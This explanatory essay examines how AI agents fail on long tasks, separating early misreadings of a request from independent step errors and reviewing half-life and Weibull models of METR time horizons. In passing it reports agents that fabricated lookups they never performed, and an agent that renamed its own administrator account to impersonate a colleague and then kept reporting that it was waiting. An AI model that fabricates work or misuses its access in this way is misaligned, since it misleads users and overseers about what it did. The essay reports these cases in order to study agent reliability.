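# One early misreading or many independent step errors: how AI agents fail on long tasks

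## What is the difference between misreading a task and making a mistake at one step?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, chooses an action, carries it out with a tool (a web browser, a command line, a company database), reads the result, and chooses again until it stops. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that runs its tool calls and determines what text the model sees next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness as part of the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, separates the model from the harness because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. Users deal with both at once, so "agent" is a convenient word for the pair.

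A run is one complete attempt at a task, made up of steps. Each step consists of a decision by the agent, the action it takes and the result it sees. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly split each step into a thought, an action and an observation. Their runs averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, and 33 on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, with the longest run taking 200 steps.

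A test at the end usually decides whether a run succeeds. On Terminal-Bench, a run passes only if the final state of the machine satisfies the task's tests, and intermediate steps earn no credit. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs on 89 of these tasks, using seven models from 2025 in three harnesses. Of these runs, 610 passed, a success rate of 34%. The success rate doesn't show how the other 1,184 runs went wrong.

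### One request, two bad runs

Suppose a user asks an agent with access to a company's customer database to "remove the old customer records". The user means the 400 accounts that were closed more than seven years ago, and wants them moved out of the live database into an archive where staff can still find them.

In one run the agent understands all this. It finds the 400 accounts and archives them one by one, but files the 212th record under the wrong customer's name. The other 399 are fine. This is a step error, a mistake made at one step by an agent that has understood the goal.

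In another run, the agent takes "old" to mean inactive for a year and "remove" to mean delete. It writes a correct query for accounts with no activity in the past twelve months, deletes them all, checks that none remain, and accurately reports what it did. Each step is correct given how the agent read the task. But the deleted accounts include customers who order every other year, and the user wanted to keep the old records in storage. This is a misreading, a wrong understanding of what the user wants that forms at or near the start and guides the later steps.

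The two can be told apart by checking whether the agent's actions match its own account of the task. An agent that understood the request perfectly could still type "months" for "years" in the query that selects the accounts. The query would then not match the agent's account of the task, and anyone who compared the two could see the error. In the run that deletes the inactive accounts, every action matches the agent's account of the task, but that account doesn't match what the user meant. The size of the damage is not a reliable test, because the typing error alone would archive every account closed more than seven months ago.

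Saying that an agent "understands" or "misreads" something need not imply a view about machine minds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses such terms for flaws that an investigator can observe in an agent's outputs and behaviour, without assuming human-like cognition. The paper also notes that the reasoning an agent writes out as it works does not always match the reasoning that produced its action. Because that text is the nearest thing to the agent's own account of its task, the side-by-side test is harder to apply to a real log than it is in principle.

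Some step errors are spreading errors, which make later steps more likely to go wrong. Suppose the agent has the right goal, but early on it saves its list of 400 accounts to a file with the customer numbers shifted down by one row. Every later step reads from that file and archives the wrong customer. This kind of error falls between a misreading and a mistake at one step. It resembles a misreading because one early fault ruins the rest of the run. But the agent had the right goal throughout, and comparing any archived record with that goal would expose the problem. Spreading is common. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled step by step, a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

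### Slips and mistakes in people

Psychologists make a similar distinction for human error. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1981) examined about 1,000 incidents in which people did something they had not intended. One person put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup, and another threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in a different room. Norman called these errors slips and set aside errors in choosing the goal itself. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), he calls errors of that second kind mistakes. A mistake begins when a person sets the wrong goal or forms the wrong plan, and even the well-executed actions that follow are part of the error.

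The psychologist James Reason makes the same division in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* by asking whether the person intended to act and, if so, whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip or a lapse (a failure of memory). If they did, and the outcome was still wrong, the error is probably a mistake. In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who prescribes the intended dose of an antibiotic, but doesn't know to adjust it for a patient's kidney disease, has made a mistake.

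An agent can also misread a task and make a mistake at one step in the same run. Under Reason's 1990 definition, quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course, a failure of execution is a slip or lapse whether or not the plan behind it was good. For example, an agent that is deleting the wrong accounts can also make an error in one of the deletions.

The old distinction is useful for agents because it helps explain why mistakes are harder to detect than slips. Norman argued in 1981 that to notice a slip, a person needs feedback and a discrepancy between what they expected and what happened. A mistake usually produces no such discrepancy, because the actions fit the wrong goal. *The Design of Everyday Things* adds that carefully monitoring those actions can even raise confidence in the decision behind them. Reason, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation,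 observes that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and remain open to debate even after someone finds them. A supervisor who watched the agent delete inactive accounts would see well-formed queries and normal confirmations, with no sign that the agent had misread the task.

Zhao and colleagues built something close to this supervisor for agents. A separate model read only the opening part of a run and judged whether the run could no longer succeed. In one condition it had only the task's name, and in the other it also had the task's core requirements. They compared the two conditions to separate failures that show in the agent's behaviour from failures that an observer can recognise only by knowing which requirement the agent has violated. Misreadings are the second kind, and they can be even harder to recognise because the written requirement itself may be open to two readings.

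The human categories only loosely match the agent ones. "Mistake" is broader than "misreading" because it includes bad plans for the right goal, such as the junior doctor's plan for treating the patient. "Step error" is also broader than "slip", since it includes poor decisions that the agent made deliberately at one step. Norman and Reason mostly describe people who act on their own purposes, whereas an agent acts on someone else's, and it misreads the task when the goal it adopts differs from what that person intended.

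Reason's general rule about error may also apply to AI agents, though this is more speculative. He argued that nearly all errors arise when something needed for correct performance is under-specified and the mind fills the gap with a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. "Old" and "remove" leave such gaps, and deletion is a very familiar way to remove a database record. Reason was writing about people, and whether language models fill gaps in the same way is an empirical question. If they do, the same vague request should tend to produce the same misreading from one run to the next.

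### Errors easily taken for misreadings

An early error can ruin everything after it without being a misreading of the task. Suppose an agent knows it must archive accounts closed more than seven years ago, but wrongly assumes that the database column for the last update holds the closing date. Its selection is wrong from the first query, yet it would still state the task correctly if asked. The agent could correct this error by looking up what the column holds, whereas to correct a misreading it needs to know what the user meant, which perhaps only the user can tell it.

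Plans can go wrong early in the same way. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The plan was bizarre, but the agent was still trying to get the right thing, an answer from Alex Turner.

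In the same study, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs, all by teams of agents, back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. These faults typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. Of these faults, 42% were wrong decisions made on adequate information and 26% were fabrications, such as a lookup that the agent reported but never performed. Another 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped, and only 4% were defects in the brief. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers expect that a human check would change some of them. The scheme has no category for misreading the request, so some of the wrong decisions may be misreadings. But a fabricated lookup is not a misreading, so an early error is poor evidence that the agent misunderstood its task.

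Other classifications also do not clearly separate the two. *TRAIL* (2025), a taxonomy of agent errors, lists task misunderstanding as a step-level decision-making error and traces it to ambiguous prompts, unclear instructions or a failure to distinguish instructions from data. Ezell and colleagues have a category for failures of understanding, which they illustrate with a coding assistant that adds payments to a web application without realising that subscriptions require recurring billing. The assistant misread the task if it thought the user wanted a single charge, but it made a factual error if it didn't know how subscriptions work.

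An agent's goal can also drift during a run. Chen and colleagues define coherence as an agent's consistency with one evolving picture of its goal, so drift is a loss of coherence. Norman's collection has a human counterpart in the person who stands in front of an open refrigerator with no idea why. In the customer database, the agent might archive the first 150 accounts correctly, after which the harness summarizes the earlier text to save space and shortens "closed more than seven years ago" to "closed". The agent would then archive every closed account it meets. A reminder of the original goal would have prevented these later errors. If the agent had misread the task from the start, reminding it of its own version of the goal would not help.

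Finally, the request itself may be wrong. Suppose the company's rules require closed accounts to stay in the live database for ten years, but the user forgets this and asks the agent to archive them after seven. An agent that does so has understood the request correctly, and the mistake is the user's.

An agent can misread a request without being to blame, because the request may be ambiguous. Ezell and colleagues contrast a prompt for "a concise summary", which is open to interpretation, with one for a summary of three sentences, which is much less so. Someone who asks for a concise summary may have a definite length in mind, but the words fit other lengths too. "Remove the old customer records" is ambiguous in the same way. A misreading can also arise between agents. In ten of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the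 task, and the agents who did the work never saw the real question. The user had asked properly and the workers may well have read their instructions correctly, but the team pursued the wrong task, which from the user's side is still a misreading.

The distinction matters for predicting failures and for catching them. Every added step is another chance of a step error, which is the idea behind half-life models of agent success. A misreading has to happen only once, and may be as likely in a short task as in a long one. A checker that compares each action with the agent's plan can catch an error in one record out of 400, but if the plan itself is to delete the wrong accounts, the actions will match it and the checker will find nothing wrong.

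## How do half-life models predict success on long tasks?

Suppose a task has n steps and the agent must get every one of them right. Suppose also that it has the same chance e of an error at each step, whatever happened at the steps before. It then gets one step right with probability 1 − e, two steps with probability (1 − e)², and the whole task with probability

success = (1 − e)^n

An agent with a 1% chance of error per step (e = 0.01) completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time. Its success rate falls to just below 50% at 69 steps and to 13% at 200 steps. If the agent that archives 400 customer accounts takes one step per account, it archives them all correctly in fewer than 2% of its runs. To succeed in 90% of runs, it would need an error rate of at most about one in 3,800 accounts.

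When the error rate per step, e, is small, the chance of completing n steps without an error, (1 − e)^n, is close to exp(−en), because ln(1 − e) is close to −e. The half-life is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Setting exp(−en) to one half gives a half-life of ln 2 / e, or roughly 0.69 / e. This is 69 steps at e = 0.01 and 693 steps at e = 0.001, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can succeed half the time on tasks ten times as long.

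The steps need not be equally hard. The chance of success depends approximately on the sum of the steps' error chances, so a single step with a 10% chance of error lowers it about as much as ten steps with a 1% chance each.

On real tasks, agents can often recover from errors that the formula would count as failures. An agent that mistypes a command, for example, usually sees an error message and tries again. For such tasks, e has to be the chance that the agent makes an error at a given step and never repairs it. An agent that errs at 1% of its steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors has a half-life of about 690 steps.

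Rahman and colleagues found that errors also cluster. Estimating e from the share of wrong steps across many runs therefore gives too high a value, because many of those errors happened in runs that had already gone wrong. Before the first error in a run, the agent's chance of error at each step is lower than this average, so more runs finish without an error than (1 − e)^n predicts.

### Measuring length in human time

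There is no standard way to count the necessary steps in a real task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks that range from one second to 30 hours of human work. The shortest are single steps, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster.

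Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempted most of these tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, although for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and each run counted as either a success or a failure. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve that relates its success rate to the task length t:

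success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and six years later OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

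Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Their METR report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Measured human times are particularly scarce for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had them for only 5 of the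 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

A 27-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for 27 hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete, according to METR's methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also excludes work that splits easily into separate pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, archiving 400 accounts one after another is a short task done 400 times, even though it fits the formula (1 − e)^n better than most software projects do.

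### Ord's constant hazard rate

METR's logistic curve resembles those psychologists use to relate a person's ability to the difficulty of a test question. The curve summarizes how often an agent succeeds but doesn't describe how it fails. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a mechanism for failure using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail.

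Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. The simplest assumption is that this rate is a constant, λ. The success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = exp(−λt)

and the half-life is ln 2 / λ. This is the step formula again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. If agents fail in this way, METR's 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, much like the half-life of a radioactive isotope.

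In a half-life model, doubling the length of a task squares the agent's success rate. An agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks should complete 64% of two-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks. An agent that can do a day's work may therefore be unable to do two days' work just by continuing for a second day. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

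Ord's explanation is that long tasks are chains of subtasks, and failing any one subtask fails the whole task. The subtasks can differ in length, because with a constant hazard rate an hour's work has the same chance of success whether it is treated as a single task, six ten-minute tasks, or one 20-minute task and forty one-minute tasks. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence for such chains and as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

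The half-life model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for an agent to complete it more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR's horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon was therefore about a quarter of the 50% horizon instead of a third, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. But across their models, Kwa and colleagues reported 80% horizons between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizons, all shorter than the half-life model predicts.

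Ord drew exponential curves over METR's published charts and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, better for some models and worse for others. The exponential curves have one adjustable number instead of two. He called for a formal statistical comparison. He expected the hazard rate to be only roughly constant, and did not know whether the pattern would hold on other collections of tasks. METR's tasks were all scored automatically, involved no other agents and put few limits on resources.

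Ord also noticed that people didn't fit the model. The human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier errors, but added that pooling testers of different ability could produce the same pattern.

### Hazard rates that fall with length

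In January 2026 Gus Hamilton carried out a formal comparison. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the hazard rate change with length:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

When k = 1, this is Ord's exponential curve. The hazard rate falls with length when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out.

Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes the same estimates as clustered around 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37.

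At k = 0.6, doubling the length of a task raises the success rate to a power of about 1.5 rather than squaring it. The agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 71% of two-hour tasks, instead of 64%. The curves differ more at lengths far from the 50% horizon. The table compares three agents (or people) with the same 50% horizon but different values of k.

| Task length | Success at k = 1 | Success at k = 0.6 | Success at k = 0.37 |
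|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A low k therefore helps on very long tasks but hurts on short ones. At a tenth of its horizon, an agent with k = 0.6 fails 16% of the time, more than twice as often as a constant hazard rate predicts.

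In February 2026 Ord accepted that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate, because the Weibull shape parameter k was significantly below 1 for every model. He did not regard the Weibull curve's better fit as decisive, since the exponential curve is a special case of it and so can never fit better.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models attempted the same tasks, and a quirk of those tasks could push every model's k in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues point out that sharing tasks makes errors in the measured horizons highly correlated between models. They also saw a jump in success between tasks under a minute and tasks over a minute, which come from different collections.

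In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. If a model's horizon lies in or near that flat stretch, its success rate will fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate predicts, regardless of how the model fails during a run.

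Newer models have improved mainly through a smaller λ, which lowers the hazard rate at every task length, while k has barely changed. In the web version of his first essay, Ord notes that dividing the hazard rate by some factor at every length multiplies every horizon by that factor, whatever the curve's shape. This would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same pace.

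The estimates for individual models are shaky, however. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so Ord expected its k to be closer to the human value. He was puzzled that the fitted k was similar to that of other models, and suspected that there was too little data on any one model.

### How far the 99% horizons diverge

Much useful work needs an agent that succeeds nearly every time, and for such work the choice of curve makes a large difference. If a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours, its 99% horizon is about 23 minutes with a constant hazard rate, 15 minutes at k = 0.9, and 84 seconds at k = 0.6. The range of k that Hamilton gives for leading models therefore leaves the 99% horizon uncertain by a factor of about ten.

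Ord estimates that the 99% horizon from METR's logistic curve is 20 times as long as the Weibull's, so a Weibull horizon of 84 seconds would correspond to nearly half an hour on the logistic curve. The data barely distinguish the two. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven models, and the logistic had a slight edge overall. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers the 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

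METR (2026) compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on it. The Weibull and the ordinary logistic curve did about equally well. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best, which fits Ord's observation that k has hardly changed as models have improved.

The same analysis showed that a few failures on easy tasks can change horizon estimates considerably. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. METR changed the results for Claude Opus 4.6 to count every task under 15 minutes as a pass, which made the fitted curve steeper. Although the altered results were strictly better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

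Measuring 99% horizons directly would require many more tasks. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

A Weibull curve can also give absurd results when extended this far. With the human value of k, a person with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about one second.

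### Task length is not time within a run

METR's data cannot show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, although the title of Ord's second essay suggests that it does. Researchers in a medical survival study record when each patient dies, but METR's horizon data include only whether a run passed, not when it went wrong. An agent that fails an eight-hour task may have made the fatal error in the first minute or the last, and the data point would be the same. In these curves, t is the time a whole task takes a human, so the curves compare success on short tasks with success on different, longer ones.

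A k below 1 therefore means only that success declines more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate predicts. This could happen because agents get better at avoiding or repairing errors during a run, because long tasks are easier per minute, or because the data mixes tasks with different constant hazard rates. Researchers would have to read the runs to find out which of these is happening.

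Repeated runs of the same task show a different problem with treating success as a series of independent chances. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent toss of a fair coin, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

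Nguyen and Fithian found the same thing across the whole data set. In 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent and the usual logistic curve were correct. Part of the apparent randomness in a 50% horizon therefore comes from which task the agent receives. A task may contain one subtask that the agent can never do, or the agent may misread the instructions the same way every time. Pass-or-fail results can't distinguish between these two causes.

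### Room for misreading in METR's tasks

METR deliberately leaves little room for misreading in its tasks, which its method page describes as "self-contained and well-specified", with clear success criteria that a program can check. To be fair to both humans and agents, METR generally gives the people who set the human times the same instructions as the agents. It acknowledges that most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a project. None of the tasks behind the January figures involved a multi-turn exchange with a person, so an agent could not ask a user what a request meant.

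The early records of failure are consistent with this. Kwa and colleagues sorted all but two of 63 failed runs by GPT-4 and o1 into poor planning or choice of tools, faulty reasoning, giving up too early, and repeating actions that had already failed. They had no category for misunderstanding the task, though a misreading could easily be classed as poor planning. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, a label that covers features such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment.

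The November tasks may be messier. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes added tasks that are much longer or more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models may have misunderstood the request, but they may just as easily have had poor judgment about what makes a good evaluation. The 27-hour horizon, however, comes from tasks with checkable answers.

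A task's designer has to decide what counts as correct before writing a check for it, though the instructions may still be unclear. To turn "remove the old customer records" into a METR task, the designer would have to define "old" and "remove". An agent could still misfile a record, but it would have much less opportunity to misread the request and delete the wrong accounts.

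## How does one possible misreading change the prediction?

The formula (1 − e)^n describes an agent that has understood its task. To allow for an agent that has not, let m be the chance that it misreads the task at the start, and assume that a run with the wrong goal always fails. The agent then succeeds only if it reads the task correctly and also gets every step right:

success = (1 − m)(1 − e)^n

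This model is illustrative. The true value of m depends on the agent and on how clear the request is, so the numbers below are only examples.

Suppose m is 0.10 and e is 0.001. The agent then starts one run in ten with the wrong goal, and when it has the right goal, it averages one unrepaired error per thousand steps.

| Task length | Agent misreads the task | Agent reads it correctly but makes a step error | Agent succeeds |
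|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 100 steps | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 1,000 steps | 10% | 57% | 33% |

Some of the misread runs also contain a step error, but those runs would have failed anyway. Misreadings cause more than 90% of failures on ten-step tasks, while step errors cause about 85% of failures on 1,000-step tasks.

The two causes are equally likely when the chance of at least one step error, 1 − (1 − e)^n, equals m. Solving for n gives

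n = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − e)

which is about 105 steps in this example. On shorter tasks the agent is more likely to misread the request than to make a step error, and on longer tasks the reverse is true. If e falls tenfold, to 0.0001, the crossover moves to about 1,050 steps.

### Fewer step errors, just as many misreadings

That tenfold improvement raises success on 1,000-step tasks from 33% to 81%. The agent still misreads 10% of them, so the share of failures caused by misreading rises from 15% to 54%. On 100-step tasks, success rises only from 81% to 89%, and misreading then causes 92% of failures. Even if it made no step errors, the agent would succeed only 90% of the time. An agent that misreads more than 1% of its tasks has no 99% horizon, because its success rate is below 99% even on the shortest tasks.

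This consequence depends on e falling faster than m. A better language model may well read requests better too, and if e and m fell by the same factor, the mix of failures would hardly change.

Some evidence suggests that the mix of errors differs between models. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites in a changing first-person context, sorts failed runs by cause. In the online setting, two of its four models, Terra and DeepSeek, failed most often by pursuing the wrong target. They either acted on an unclear reference without resolving it or kept to a target after the request had changed. These errors made up 45.7% of the two models' online failures. The other two models, Kimi and a smaller Qwen model, most often failed to match the user's description to the right item on the website. The comparison is only suggestive, since it doesn't follow one model as its steps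 become more accurate, and missing a change halfway through a task is different from misreading the request at the start.

### Are longer tasks easier to misread?

The value of m is the same for a 10-step task and a 1,000-step one. For example, the request to "remove the old customer records" has the same two ambiguous words whether the database holds 40 old accounts or 4,000. The larger database gives the agent more chances to misfile a record, but doesn't make it more likely to misunderstand "old".

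Other tasks are longer because they contain more decisions. A user who asks an agent to rebuild the whole customer database leaves open which fields to keep, who may see them, and what to do with duplicates. If there are c such choices and the agent misreads each one independently with probability q, then

success = (1 − q)^c × (1 − e)^n

Suppose there is one unstated choice for every 100 steps, so that c = n/100. The success rate is then exponential in n again, because both of its factors are. With q = 0.10, the choices add about 0.001 to the chance of failure at each step, as much as the step errors themselves, and success on 1,000-step tasks falls from 33% with a single choice to 13%. There is no longer a crossover, because the risk from both causes grows with length at the same rate. A half-life model would fit this agent well, and no one could tell from its success rates that half of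 the risk came from misreading.

The choices are unlikely to be fully independent, though. An agent that wrongly thinks the user wants the smallest possible database will probably drop fields, merge duplicates and delete history, all because of that one mistake. Its chance of misreading the task then depends on how many separate things it must understand about what the user wants, and that number may grow much more slowly than the number of steps.

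Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to discover that it has the wrong goal. If it has a 5% chance of noticing and correcting a misreading at each of ten points in a run, only about 60% of its misreadings remain uncorrected at the end. This would make long tasks safer from misreading than short ones, provided agents used the evidence they saw. But in 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something contradicted the error before the run failed, and the agents acted on it in only seven. These figures understate how often agents recover, because the sample excludes runs in which the agent noticed its error and went on to succeed. Most of the errors were probably not misreadings either. But *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, describes a similar problem in a purchase-order task where new messages changed the rules, the budget and the choice of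 vendor. Once an agent had built an early decision into its plan, it often did not repair the whole order in response to later evidence.

Human check-ins could raise or lower m. A user who checks the work every hour will check a ten-hour task more times than a one-hour task, but a user who hands over a week's work to avoid thinking about it may not look until the end. If people supervise longer tasks less closely, misreadings are more likely to survive in them, because of the lighter supervision rather than the number of steps.

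What happens at a check-in also matters. *RealCLI* (2026), an evaluation of people and command-line agents working together, compared runs with and without interaction. Average pass rates differed by only 0.6 percentage points, but 36.5% of matched trials had different outcomes, with 17.9% going from failing to passing and 18.5% from passing to failing. Some of these reversals would occur between any two runs of the same task. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that more conversation reduces misunderstandings.

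Even if m stays the same at every length, a misreading wastes more work on a longer task. With m at 10%, misreadings spoil an average of one step per run on ten-step tasks and 100 steps per run on 1,000-step tasks. Step errors cause nearly six times as many failures as misreadings on the 1,000-step tasks, but if each one spoils only its own step, they spoil less than one step per run. If each step error instead ruined everything after it, step errors would spoil about 330 steps per run, more than three times as many as misreadings. (The harm done is a separate matter again, since it depends on what the agent was able to change.)

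### Why a falling hazard rate does not identify misreading

In the two-cause model, the agent has a 10% chance of going wrong at the very start and a 0.1% chance at each step after that, so its hazard rate falls after the start. Adding the misreadings shortens the 50% horizon by 15%, from 693 steps to 587, but shortens the 80% horizon by 47%, from 223 steps to 118. The 80% horizon is now about a fifth of the 50% horizon instead of a third.

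The Weibull fits that Ord found persuasive show a similar pattern in real agents. The same curve shape also appears when some tasks are harder than others, so it doesn't establish that misreadings are the cause.

Statisticians have known about this effect since at least 1963, when Frank Proschan studied how long the air-conditioning units on Boeing 720 airliners ran between failures. *Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013), a University of Surrey blog post, recounts that Proschan worried about pooling failure times from different aircraft, because this assumes that all the units are alike. Even if each unit has a constant failure rate, the pooled data can show a falling rate.

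A group's overall hazard rate can fall over time because its riskier members fail first, even if no individual becomes safer. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give an example with two groups whose hazard rates are constant at 0.06 and 0.01, with 80% of the population starting in the riskier group. The overall hazard rate is 0.05 at first but falls to about 0.014 by time 75, because almost everyone left belongs to the safer group. Vaupel and Yashin apply this to released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. Each former prisoner might become less likely to reoffend, or there might be two groups, the "reformed" and the "incorrigible", each with its own constant risk.

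In this example, tasks take the place of the prisoners. Suppose that half the tasks of each length are harder and half are easier. The agent has a constant hazard rate in each group, with a half-life of 30 minutes on the harder tasks and four hours on the easier ones. The last column of the table shows the prediction from a single constant hazard rate, based on the agent's results on 30-minute tasks.

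| Task length | Success on harder tasks | Success on easier tasks | Success on all tasks | Constant-hazard prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 92% | 71% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 84% | 55% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 6% |

At four hours, nearly all the agent's successes are on easier tasks, so its overall success rate falls slowly from there. Anyone who saw only the overall rates would infer a falling hazard rate, even though this agent never misreads anything and its hazard rate is constant on every task.

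The two-cause model is also a mixture of two groups, runs that fail immediately and runs with a constant hazard rate. Pass rates at different task lengths can't show which mixture produced them.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved a general version of this result for METR's logistic curves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can produce exactly the same curve. This condition holds for all the ratios Kwa and colleagues reported. Tasks with rising hazard rates can also produce the same curve if they differ enough in difficulty.

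Vaupel and Yashin suggest looking for hidden differences between individuals when evidence about them doesn't match the curve for the population. There is such evidence for agents. On METR's tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 often either succeeds on every attempt at a task or fails on every attempt, which shows that tasks of the same length do not carry the same risk.

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the information that the curve lacks. If a task has a constant hazard rate λ, one run of length t succeeds with probability exp(−λt). Two runs both succeed with probability exp(−2λt), the same as one run of twice the length. This remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks if the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Two runs of a one-hour task should therefore both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If they both succeed less often than that, the hazard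 rate falls during a task, and if more often, it rises.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model whose entire 95% interval indicated a falling hazard rate. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, comparisons between separate batches of runs all pointed to a rising rate. The evidence was weaker in the newer release, where results for three of the five strong models with enough data also pointed to a rising rate, but none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. A rising rate could mean that errors compound during a task or that difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao argues that telling these apart would require experiments with the same task at several lengths.

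Even this test would not reliably find misreadings. If the agent misreads the same 10% of tasks in every run and has a constant hazard rate on the rest, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, so the test would show a constant hazard rate. If every run instead has its own 10% chance of a misreading, the two one-hour runs both succeed less often than the two-hour run, and the hazard rate appears to fall, but neither result shows why the runs failed.

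### Do correlated errors make success fall faster?

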